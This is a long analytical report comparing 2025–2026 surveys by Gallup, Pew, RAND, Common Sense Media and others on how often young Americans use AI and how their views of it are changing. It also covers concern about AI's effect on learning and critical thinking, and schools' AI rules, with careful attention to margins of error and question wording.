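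In surveys that count anyone who uses AI for a given purpose, the share of users can also rise without much change in how often people use it. In Pew's survey, 23% of teenagers did "a little" of their schoolwork with chatbots, more than twice the 10% who did all or most of it that way. A pupil who gets help with one essay a term counts as a user in this kind of survey, but not in Gallup's weekly figure.

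Conversely, two groups can be equally likely to use AI but differ in how often they use it. RAND found male and female students equally likely to use AI, whereas in the Lumina study 27% of male college students used it daily for coursework, compared with 17% of female students, though the two samples differ in age.

Even surveys taken a week apart found quite different levels of use. Pew found that 31% of adults under 30 used chatbots daily, while Gallup found that 22% of Gen Z used AI daily. One would expect Pew's figure to be lower, since chatbots are only one kind of AI and Gallup's sample includes school pupils, who use AI more than adults do. One possible reason is that Pew offered three daily options ("almost constantly", "several times a day" and "about once a day"), while Gallup offered only one. Having several daily options may make daily use seem normal and lead more people to report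 it. The nine-point gap is more than twice the change in weekly use that Gallup measured, so it is safer to compare each survey with its own past results than with another survey.

Search engines also complicate the question, because many now put an AI-written summary above their results. Pew found that 72% of adults under 30 read these summaries, while 66% use chatbots. Someone who reads the summaries every day may not think of that as using AI. Gallup's survey defined generative AI as technology that creates new content from a person's instructions, which does not bring searching to mind.

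*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, gives some idea of how much this matters. The polling company SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from March 18 to 26, 2026. The introduction to the questions named search summaries as an example of AI. Three-quarters of the children had used them, compared with 67% who had used chatbots.

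In the Common Sense survey, 56% of those aged 13 to 15 and 61% of those aged 16 and 17 used AI at least weekly, which is still close to Gallup's 56% for school pupils. The surveys differed more on the share who never use AI, which was about one in ten of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey and 19% of Gen Z in Gallup's. Part of that gap is due to age, but it suggests that reminding people about search summaries mostly changes their answer from "never" to "sometimes". Gallup may therefore be missing some occasional users who don't count their searches, without understating weekly use by much. The Common Sense survey was the first in its series, so it can't show a trend.

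Gallup's question also doesn't measure how much people do with AI each time. Someone who went from asking one question a day to using AI for an hour a day between the surveys would still be in the "daily" group. The St. Louis Fed's economists found that workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, and they expect use to deepen as more people gain experience. If young people follow the same pattern, the amount they do with AI could grow for years after the number of users has stopped rising. AI companies' records of conversations could show this more directly, but the economists point out that researchers who classify such conversations usually don't know the user's occupation.

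### How much of the plateau survives

The share of young people who use AI at all has nearly levelled off. Gallup's figure rose by two points in a year, and Pew found no recent increase in ChatGPT use among the youngest adults. Weekly use among people who have left school probably grew slowly, if at all, since Gallup's three-point rise is well within the survey's margin of error and RAND found little change among college students.

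The word "plateau" is misleading for pupils. Many more of them used AI for homework in December 2025 than in May, and Gallup's figures are consistent with a substantial rise in their weekly use. It would be more accurate to say that most of Gen Z had already tried AI by early 2025 and that the younger half was still finding new uses for it.

### Reluctance, saturation or measurement

Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher, told Axios that the flat figures reflect a "reticent acceptance" that AI is here to stay. This is a reasonable explanation for why use did not fall as young people's feelings about AI grew more negative. Many angry young people use AI, and about half of pupils expect to need it in further study. The explanation also fits RAND's results, which show that students' use of AI for homework rose while more of them worried about its effect on their thinking.

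Reluctance is a less convincing explanation for why use did not grow faster. If dislike were the main reason, it should have slowed pupils' use too, yet their use of AI for homework rose sharply while their worries increased. Some young people surely limit or avoid their use of AI because they dislike it, but the share of non-users did not grow as anger rose.

Saturation, when nearly everyone likely to take up a technology has done so, fits the pattern across ages better. Use grew least among college students and the youngest adults, who already used AI a great deal, and most among middle school pupils and people over 30, who had used it less. However, about half of Gen Z still does not use AI every week, which counts against this explanation.

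The ceiling may be lower than that because some people have little reason to use AI weekly. In 2025, Gallup found that 59% of Gen Z adults used AI at least monthly but only 30% did so for their work, and 29% of workers said AI did not exist for their kind of job. A young person who has left school and stocks shelves might need a chatbot only occasionally. This ceiling can rise when jobs or tools change. By February 2026, 41% of employed adults under 30 in Pew's survey used chatbots for work tasks at least sometimes, but Pew's question differs too much from Gallup's to tell how much of that use was new.

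Measurement explains most of the apparent conflict between Gallup and RAND. It also explains some of the flatness, because with 1,572 respondents Gallup would have struggled to detect a true rise of several points in weekly use. Saturation, unlike measurement, can explain why growth differed so much by age within both RAND's and Pew's surveys, and it implies that growth among pupils will slow as their use approaches that of college students. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's panel, told Prothero that she expects younger students to use AI "more and more". Middle school pupils, at 46% in December, still had the most room to do so.

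## Whether other polls find the same turn among the young

Gallup's Gen Z results compare only 2025 and 2026, but two other American surveys have asked adults of all ages the same question for several years. In both, people under 30 were at least ten points less negative about AI than the average adult in 2023, and more negative than average by 2026.

### Pew's yearly question

The Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults that Pew ran from June 22 to 28, 2026.

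| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More concerned than excited** | | | | | | |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| **More excited than concerned** | | | | | | |
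| Ages 18–29 | 25% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 14% | 11% |

Every age group became more concerned about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Concern then changed little among people in their 30s and 40s and those over 65, and fell among those aged 50 to 64. Among people under 30, concern rose another 16 points from August 2024 to June 2026, and for the first time most of them were more concerned than excited.

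The 2021 figures are slightly less comparable than the rest because that year's question began with a description of AI programs and the human tasks they learn, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The rise among under-30s is slightly larger, at 26 points, when measured from 2022 instead.

Pew's margin of error is 1.8 points for the whole sample but much wider for a single age group. If each survey had about 400 respondents under 30, the margin for that group would be about 5.3 points on a single result and about 7.5 points on a change between two surveys. The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 would barely exceed that 7.5-point margin, but the 16-point rise since 2024 would be more than double it.

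Pew found rising concern over roughly the same year that Gallup found almost no change in anxiety. The two results are compatible because Pew asks people to weigh two feelings against each other, while Gallup asks about each one separately. Someone who was equally anxious and excited in 2025 and then lost the excitement would give Pew a more negative answer in 2026 but give Gallup the same answer about anxiety. Pew doesn't ask about anger, so its results cannot confirm that part of Gallup's findings.

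Excitement fell three points in Pew's survey and 14 in Gallup's. Pew counts people as excited only if their excitement outweighs their concern, and few under-30s felt that way even in 2025. Gallup counts anyone who agrees that AI excites them, including those who are also anxious.

Pew's results make it unlikely that young people were just unusually enthusiastic about AI when Gallup surveyed them in March 2025. Concern among under-30s was eight points higher in June 2025 than in August 2024, so the turn may have begun before Gallup's first survey.

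### Why concern among all adults has not risen

In Pew's surveys, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in 2023, and 52% were in 2026. Over those three years concern rose by 13 points among under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. If the first group makes up about 20% of adults and the second about 24%, their effects on the national figure nearly cancel:

Ages 18–29: +13 × 0.20 ≈ +2.6 points

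Ages 50–64: −12 × 0.24 ≈ −2.9 points

Young adults have caught up with older adults partly because some older adults became less concerned. In 2024, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI was 17 points lower than the share among people aged 50 to 64. By 2026 it was eight points higher. It was still four points lower than among over-65s, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

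### The Bentley-Gallup survey

Gallup and Bentley University ask American adults each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who answered "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was larger than in any other age group.

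Young adults also lost trust in companies. The share with no trust at all that businesses will use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year, while the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust slipped only from 31% to 27%. (Both Pew and Bentley-Gallup also found more young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.)

The single-year changes are less certain than they look. If the survey included 300 people aged 18 to 29 each year, and weighting widened the margin of error as much as in the Gen Z survey, the margin of error for a change between two years would be about 12 points. The one-year rise of 11 points in "more harm" answers would fall just inside that margin, while the 20-point rise since 2024 would exceed it.

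The two series give different accounts of older people. Among all adults, the share who see more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Taking out the under-30s, again as a fifth of adults, gives approximate figures for everyone aged 30 and over:

| Aged 30 and over (estimates) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 43% | 30% | 37% |
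| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 55% | 51% | 51% |

Older adults also became about seven points more negative in the last year in the Bentley-Gallup survey, but not in Pew's. The questions differ, and a person can remain concerned about AI while changing their mind about whether it does more harm than good. But in both surveys, older adults are less negative than they were in 2023, while young adults are much more negative.

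### Age, period and cohort effects

Researchers who compare age groups over time distinguish three influences on opinion. An age effect comes from growing older or reaching a stage of life, such as looking for a first job. A period effect comes from events that people of all ages live through at once, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, perhaps because some first used AI at school and others in mid-career.

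No survey can fully separate the three, because a person's year of birth is always the survey year minus their age. Suppose that concern rises by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Replacing these with *a* + *k*, *p* − *k* and *c* + *k* leaves every prediction the same, whatever the value of *k*, because the additions cancel:

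*k* × age − *k* × year + *k* × (year − age) = 0

A steady rise in concern could therefore be a period effect or a combination of ageing and generational change, and more data of the same kind would not settle which. Sudden changes are more informative, because ageing and generational replacement go on at the same pace every year. Concern among Pew's under-30s changed by −2, +13, −3, +8 and +8 points from one survey to the next, and events explain such uneven changes much better than ageing and generational replacement do.

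Pew's table also avoids a complication in Gallup's comparison, because Pew's youngest group is always aged 18 to 29, whereas Gen Z was a year older in Gallup's second survey.

The age group's membership changes slowly. Between 2024 and 2026, people born in about 1995 and 1996 left the group and those born in about 2007 and 2008 joined, which replaced two birth years out of 12. Turnover could explain the whole 16-point rise only if nearly all the newcomers were more concerned than excited and almost none of those who left were. If the newcomers were 20 points more concerned than the people they replaced, turnover would add only about three points. Most of the rise must have come from people who were in the age group in both years and changed their minds.

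The tables cannot show why the events of these two years affected young adults more than others. Many people in their 20s are starting careers, and any generation might have reacted the same way at that age. If so, concern should ease as today's young adults settle into work, and the next group of 20-year-olds should be just as worried. But something about Gen Z's experience may instead have given it a lasting view of AI, in which case its concern should persist into its 30s and 40s. Pew's next age group spans 20 years, so its published table would take a long time to show which explanation is right.

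### Teenagers are more hopeful

The evidence for a turn is much weaker among people under 18. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, McClain and colleagues found that more than twice as many expected AI to be good for them personally over the next 20 years as expected it to be bad. Gottfried and colleagues reported what adults expected over the next 20 years, from Pew's February 2026 survey.

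| Expected effect of AI over the next 20 years | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| On themselves, ages 13–17 | 36% | 15% |
| On themselves, ages 18–29 | 20% | 37% |
| On society, ages 13–17 | 31% | 26% |
| On society, ages 18–29 | 14% | 48% |

Pew reached the teenagers through their parents and used a different panel for the adults, and the surveys were about four months apart. These differences could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but hardly a reversal from mostly positive to mostly negative views. Gallup found a similar divide in 2025, when anxiety about AI was far more common among Gen Z adults than among pupils.

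An average for people aged 14 to 29 therefore combines two groups with different outlooks. The Pew survey measured teenagers' views at only one point in time, so their hopes may also have faded since 2024 from a higher starting point. It also can't show whether today's teenagers will become more pessimistic after they leave school, as an age effect would imply, or remain more hopeful than people slightly older than them.

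Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group in Pew's February survey. Among them, 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this 13-point gap arose because more of the older group were unsure (21%, compared with 8% of under-30s). Excluding people who were unsure, about 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected harm, a gap of eight points.

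### Little change from spring to summer 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI in two surveys in 2026. The first ran from February 17 to March 20, which includes the dates of Gallup's Gen Z survey, and the second from June 16 to July 19. Each had just over 1,300 respondents. In the first, 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% in the second. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes this as no statistical change.

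Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of both surveys by age. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the share expecting a negative effect fell from 53% to 47%. Only 222 people in that age group took part in the first survey and 213 in the second, so the fall could easily be chance. Under-30s were the most negative age group both times. In the summer survey, 30% of them expected a "very negative" effect, compared with 14% of people aged 65 and over.

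Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more adults expected AI to help than to harm, but even there under-30s were less hopeful. In the spring survey, 43% of them expected a positive effect, compared with 63% of people aged 65 and over.

Annenberg's result gives some reason to doubt that young people are turning against AI ever faster, but it is consistent with Pew's trend. If concern among young adults had kept growing by eight points a year, it would have risen by less than three points in four months, too little for the survey to detect. Much of the increase that Pew found between June 2025 and June 2026 may also have happened before Annenberg's first survey. Annenberg would have detected a large change, since it found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among all adults in the same months.

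Annenberg's comparison, unlike Gallup's published one, mostly uses the same people, with 1,241 respondents taking part both times. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the answers kept exactly the same pattern. Some of the changes probably came from carelessness or uncertainty about which answer to choose.

The Annenberg survey also helps rule out unfamiliarity with AI as the reason young adults are so negative about it. Among all adults, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and several other traits. But adults under 30 used AI about as heavily as adults overall (37% and 34% were heavy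 users in the summer) and were still more pessimistic.

### Newer polls of young adults

The Harvard Youth Poll, now published twice a year by the university's Institute of Politics (IOP), has tracked young Americans' political views since 2000. The autumn 2026 edition surveyed 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 from September 30 to October 7, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% saw AI replacing jobs as a serious threat to their long-term financial security.

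Harvard's results do not yet show a trend in general attitudes. A year earlier, Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* found that 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more. The published results of the spring 2026 edition, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), contain no question on AI. The poll does show that pessimism among young adults in 2025 and 2026 is not limited to Gallup's respondents. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reported in August that an Axios survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 also found suspicion and mistrust of AI.

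Young Americans have become gloomier about more than AI. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) compares the autumn Harvard poll with earlier editions. The share who expected to be better off than their parents fell from 39% in autumn 2021 to 25%, and the share who expected to be worse off rose from 17% to 27%. Only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest figure in the poll's history. Some of the turn against AI may therefore be part of a wider loss of confidence. These polls cannot show how much, because none reports how the same people's views of AI and the future changed together.

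Concern may also have started to rise again among adults in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports this rise in a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its percentages are harder to compare with those of the other surveys here.

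### Which polls are independent of Gallup's

The Gen Z and Bentley-Gallup surveys both draw on the Gallup Panel. If young people who like AI became less willing to answer Gallup's questionnaires between 2025 and 2026, both surveys would show a fall in enthusiasm even if the population's views had not changed. Their agreement is still useful because the questions and sponsors differ, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between surveys that use separate panels.

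| Survey | Source of respondents | Young people covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup's Gen Z survey | Gallup Panel | Ages 14–29 |
| Bentley-Gallup | Gallup Panel | Ages 18–29, within a survey of adults |
| Pew, adults | Pew's American Trends Panel | Ages 18–29, within a survey of adults |
| Pew, teenagers | Ipsos KnowledgePanel, through parents | Ages 13–17 |
| Harvard Youth Poll | Ipsos KnowledgePanel | Ages 18–29 |
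| Annenberg | Probability-based panel; SSRS did the interviews | Ages 18–29, within a survey of adults |

Pew's adult survey is the best check on Gallup's trend because it has a separate panel and a longer run of results. Annenberg and Harvard provide independent evidence that young adults are pessimistic, but not that they became more pessimistic during the year Gallup measured. All six surveys could miss the views of people who refuse to join panels.

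### Whether the turn is American

Adults in most of the countries where Gallup has published results feel better about AI than Americans do about its future. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported in September that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries and that worry was high in the West. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

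An average of 57% of these people had never used AI, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). The article also notes that Gallup did the study with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho acknowledge in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that comparisons are difficult because a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

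Gault (2026) explains in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Among individual Americans, by contrast, those who use AI more view it more favourably. Both patterns can hold because countries with many users also differ in their wealth, labour markets and news coverage. A comparison of countries therefore cannot show how using AI affects a person's opinion.

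Other international surveys give a more mixed picture. Pew's 37-country study, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found both concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

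Americans are among the more worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries surveyed. YouGov found more negative views in English-speaking countries than in western Europe.

Results for all adults reveal little about the young. In Pew's 25 countries, older people were especially likely to be more concerned than excited, as they were in the United States until young Americans caught up. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) cites a European Commission survey of 18 countries in which younger, poorer and less educated people were the most afraid of losing work to AI. A single survey about jobs cannot show that young Europeans have changed their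 minds about AI as a whole, though the article calls Europe's picture "the same one" as America's.

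## What young people say about learning, thinking and school rules

The most widely shared worry in the 2026 survey was about learning. Gallup asked how likely it was that AI built mainly to speed up tasks would make learning harder in the future. 34% chose "very likely" and 46% chose "somewhat likely", for a total of 80%. K-12 Dive (2026) reports totals of 74% for K-12 students and 83% for Gen Z adults.

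In its summary, Gallup describes the 80% as believing that using AI tools will make it harder "for them to learn", but the question was about one kind of AI and did not specify whose learning would suffer. A college student who thinks homework apps are bad for children but her own use is harmless could honestly answer "very likely".

The wording may also have encouraged agreement. Respondents could rate only how likely the harm was and could not say that AI would make learning easier, and "somewhat likely" is a weak form of agreement. Gallup published no 2025 result for this question, so it can't be used to tell whether the worry has grown.

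Younger, male and Black respondents answered "very likely" much less often than others did. These groups also use AI more than average, which fits the general link between use and favourable opinions.

### Less help expected, but little more harm

Gallup asked a more balanced question about three abilities. Respondents rated how much AI would "help or hurt" each one in their own lives, and could also say it would do neither.

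| Expected effect of AI on the ability to ... | Help, 2025 → 2026 | Hurt, 2025 → 2026 | Neither (by subtraction), 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for accurate information | 43% → 37% | 38% → 39% | 19% → 24% |
| Come up with new ideas | 42% → 31% | 36% → 38% | 22% → 31% |
| Think carefully about information | 22% → 25% | 49% → 42% | 29% → 33% |

The 2025 figures come from Gallup's first report and the 2026 figures from Gallup's article on the new survey. The margin of error for a change between the two years is about 4.3 percentage points.

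The share of young people expecting AI to help them come up with new ideas fell by 11 points, while the share expecting harm rose by only two, which could be chance. For searching for information, the share expecting help fell by six points and the share expecting harm rose by one. In both cases, most of the lost optimism became indifference rather than fear.

The share of young people who think AI can help them work faster fell by ten points, and the share who think it can help them learn faster fell by seven.

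The share of respondents who expect AI to help careful thinking rose slightly, and the share who expect AI to harm it fell. This suggests that worsening feelings about AI did not simply make every answer about it more negative.

Young people also seem to distinguish between AI making a task easier and AI improving their own abilities. In 2025, 72% agreed that AI could help them find information more easily, but only 43% expected it to help their ability to search for accurate information.

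### Gallup and RAND on critical thinking

Concern about critical thinking appears to have fallen since 2025, although Gallup describes it as "not significantly different." The share expecting AI to hurt their careful thinking fell by seven points, well over the 4.3-point margin of error, and Gallup reports a fall of the same size in the "learn faster" item as a real decline.

Gallup may have tested the change in the share expecting AI to help, which rose by only three points, since its article reports the changes for the other two abilities that way. Alternatively, one of the published figures could be wrong. In either case, the survey provides no evidence that Gen Z became more worried about its own critical thinking. For this skill at least, that undercuts the article's conclusion that young people are "more widely questioning" AI's effects on their cognitive skills.

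RAND's youth panel, the source of the homework figures above, points the other way. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, the share of students who believe that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%. Prothero dates the change to between February and December 2025 and gives results by level of schooling:

| AI use harms critical thinking | February 2025 | December 2025 |
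|---|---|---|
| Middle school students | 48% | 68% |
| High school students | 55% | 65% |
| College students | Not given | 70% |

The overall rise of 13 points is about twice the margin of error estimated earlier for RAND's homework results. The changes within each school level are less certain. If each survey had about 400 students at each level, the margin of error on a change would be about ten points, so the rise in middle schools would be clear but the rise in high schools would be borderline.

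Growth in AI use probably hid part of the increase in concern. CSBA reports that 60% of students who used AI saw harm, compared with 78% of those who did not. If the gap was as wide at the start of 2025, a 14-point rise in use would by itself have lowered the overall figure by two or three points. Concern must then have risen by more than 13 points among students with similar AI habits.

Timing cannot explain why RAND found a rise and Gallup did not, because the two periods nearly coincide. RAND questioned only students, whereas Gallup's sample includes many people who have finished their education, but this is not a good explanation either. Suppose half of Gen Z are students, and that their concern rose by 13 points as RAND found. Concern among the other half would have had to fall by 27 points to produce Gallup's overall fall of seven:

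(0.5 × 13) + (0.5 × −27) = −7

Nothing else in Gallup's results suggests such a collapse, and adults were more likely than pupils to expect AI to make learning harder.

The difference in wording is a more likely reason. Gallup asked people to predict AI's effect on their own lives. MeriTalk SLG reports RAND's result as the share who said that increased use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking skills, without specifying whose. A student can believe that AI harms her classmates' thinking and still trust herself to use it sensibly. Students may also have heard more warnings from teachers and the news during 2025, which could have changed their view of students in general more than their view of themselves.

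RAND's result is good evidence that students increasingly see AI as harmful to critical thinking. It does not show that they increasingly feel the harm themselves, and Gallup's result does not support that idea. RAND's Heather Schwartz told Prothero that believing AI harms your critical thinking "isn't proof" that it does. But she was concerned about students who use AI for what she calls first-draft thinking, such as working out the first step of a maths problem.

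Fortune (2026) reports similar worries among teenagers in Pew's autumn 2025 survey. About a quarter were concerned about AI's impact on society, most often because they thought people in general would rely on it too much and lose their creativity and critical thinking.

### What teenagers say about their own schoolwork

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a newer survey published in August, asked 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 about their own experience. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed them between April 30 and May 14. It recruited 682 from its probability-based panel and 335 from an opt-in source, then adjusted the weights to reduce bias. The stated margin of error is 4.3 points.

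Seven in ten of these teenagers used AI for schoolwork. Among those who did, 39% felt they were "missing out on learning" when they used it to complete assignments, and 38% agreed with the statement "I come up with fewer of my own ideas because AI is available". But 66% said AI helped them understand their schoolwork as well as finish it faster, and 51% said it made them more successful students. Some must have felt both that AI helped them understand and that they were missing out, since 66% and 39% add up to more than 100%.

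Together, the surveys suggest that young people see more harm in AI's general effects than in its effects on themselves.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | See harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | All Gen Z | Whether AI built mainly for speed will make learning harder | 80% |
| RAND, December 2025 | Students from middle school to college | Whether using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking | 67% |
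| Gallup, 2026 | All Gen Z | AI's effect on their own careful thinking | 42% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Teenagers who use AI for schoolwork | Whether they miss out on learning when AI helps complete assignments | 39% |

The pattern holds but is weaker when only AI users are compared. In RAND's survey, 60% of AI users saw harm, and in Common Sense Media's, 39% felt they were missing out. The questions also differ in other ways, so the distinction between oneself and others probably explains only part of the pattern.

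Common Sense Media announced the results in a press release, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Researchers use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. The release bases the claim in its headline on the 63% of AI users who get answers from AI in at least one of three ways: 35% fix or improve the answer using what they know, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% use it unchanged.

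These habits involve different amounts of thought. A pupil who spots and corrects an error in an AI answer is still using her knowledge, though she has skipped the work of reaching an answer alone. About 18% of all teenagers have ever used an AI answer unchanged (25% of the 70% who use AI for schoolwork). Among AI users, 77% get help without asking for a direct answer, for example by checking finished work or asking for feedback on their own drafts. When stuck on schoolwork, 10% of all teenagers usually turn first to an AI tool, while 65% start by trying to solve the problem themselves or asking another person.

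The survey did not measure how often pupils did these things, so a pupil who copied one answer in the whole year counts the same as one who copies every night. Common Sense Media also has an interest in the subject, since it launched a digital literacy curriculum on the day it published the results. The institute behind the survey takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

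### What schools allow

Gallup found large changes in what pupils reported about their schools.

| What K-12 students report | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School has rules on AI | 51% | 74% |
| Can use AI tools on school computers | 36% | 49% |
| May use AI for schoolwork (where rules exist) | 55% | 65% |
| School provides AI tools for schoolwork | Not asked | 28% |

The figures for permission cover only pupils whose schools have rules. Multiplying them by the share with rules gives the share of all pupils who have both rules and permission:

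2025: 0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 28%

2026: 0.74 × 0.65 ≈ 48%

The share of pupils with rules but without clear permission to use AI barely changed, from about 23% to 26%, so most of the growth in rules came from rules that let pupils use AI. Gallup counts pupils as having permission even if they said it depended on the teacher or assignment.

More pupils are allowed to use AI than are given AI tools by their school. Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher, suggested to Walsh that schools that cannot afford licences for everyone may let pupils use free chatbots or a family subscription instead.

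Differences by wealth appear to have shifted. In 2025, Gallup found that 39% of pupils in the richest counties had permission to use AI, compared with 15% in the poorest. In 2026, pupils from lower-income households were more likely than others to report having permission and school-provided tools, though they were still the least likely to report rules. Gallup compared counties in 2025 and households in 2026, so the change of measure may explain part of the shift.

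RAND's figures for rules are much lower than Gallup's. About a third of middle and high school students told RAND in December 2025 that their school had a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, and K-12 Dive reports that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted it. According to Prothero, the remaining students had no rule, did not know of one or said it depended on the teacher. A student whose English teacher allows AI and whose history teacher forbids it could tell Gallup that the school has rules but tell RAND that it has no schoolwide rule.

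Common Sense Media's figures are in between. A third of teenagers said they could use AI and understood the rules, and 23% said their school banned it, so 56% said they knew the rules. Another 35% did not know or understand the rules, and 9% thought there were none. More than a quarter said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher.

Pupils do not always understand or follow school rules on AI. In 2025, only 36% of pupils whose schools had rules told Gallup the rules were "extremely clear", and 47% of pupils had at some point wanted to use AI for schoolwork but were unsure whether they could. Gallup published no newer figures on clarity. Blocking AI also has limits. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device.

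### Prepared for AI, and suspicious of classmates

The share of pupils who expect to know how to use AI in their daily lives when they leave high school rose from 44% to 56%. Gallup says changes at schools may partly explain the increase. In 2025, Gallup found that 57% of pupils whose schools allowed AI felt they would be prepared, compared with 32% of those whose schools did not.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how much of the rise permission could explain. If 57% of the 28% with permission felt prepared in 2025, the rate among all other pupils was:

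(44 − 0.28 × 57) ÷ 0.72 ≈ 39%

Pupils with and without clear permission therefore differed by about 18 points. The share with permission grew by about 20 points between 2025 and 2026. Even if permission caused the whole difference, this increase would explain only about four of the 12 points (0.20 × 18). The rest must have come from something else, perhaps another year of using AI at home or better teaching where schools already allowed it.

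Gallup asked pupils for a prediction and did not test their skills, so those who feel prepared may not be. Teenagers also don't rank AI skills very highly. When Common Sense Media asked them to choose the three skills that would matter most in adult life, 21% included using AI tools effectively, while 50% included fact checking and critical thinking.

The share of pupils who think that most or all of their classmates use AI for schoolwork when they aren't supposed to also rose from 32% to 41%, an increase larger than the 6.3-point margin of error for pupils. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked about classmates because pupils may not want to admit to breaking rules themselves.

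The 41% measures suspicion, so it cannot be used to estimate cheating. Pupils may be guessing or basing their answer on a few friends. Part of the rise could also come from the new rules, since AI use that broke no rule before may break one now. Students also disagree about what counts as cheating. Prothero reports that in RAND's survey, 45% of students called it cheating to get homework answers from AI, and most did not object to its other uses. Even so, 64% of high school students worried about being accused of using AI to cheat.

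### Whether guidance makes students less angry

Hrynowski says students feel less anxious and angry when a teacher shows them a good way to learn with AI, which supports Gallup's main advice to schools. If he is right, schools could improve pupils' feelings about AI by teaching them to use it. But between 2025 and 2026, AI rules and permission to use AI spread quickly in schools while anger rose and excitement fell.

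This looks like strong evidence against him, but the test is weaker than it seems. Gallup published the changes in feelings only for Gen Z as a whole. Judging by how the results for pupils and adults combine, pupils make up a little over a third of the weighted total. Suppose that guidance lowers a pupil's chance of being angry by 20 points, which would be a very large effect, and that another 20% of pupils received guidance during the year. The effect on anger in the whole generation would be:

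0.20 × 20 × 0.36 ≈ 1.4 points

Anger rose by nine points overall, which would hide an effect of this size. If anger among adults rose by about 14 points, pupils might not have become angrier. Without separate results for pupils, we can't tell from the trend whether guidance helps. The generation's mood still worsened as more schools adopted rules.

Schools can also have rules about AI without teaching students how to learn with it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teenagers said a teacher had discussed in class when they should and should not use AI for schoolwork. Only 27% had heard from a teacher how AI can support learning, and 26% how to tell whether its information is accurate.

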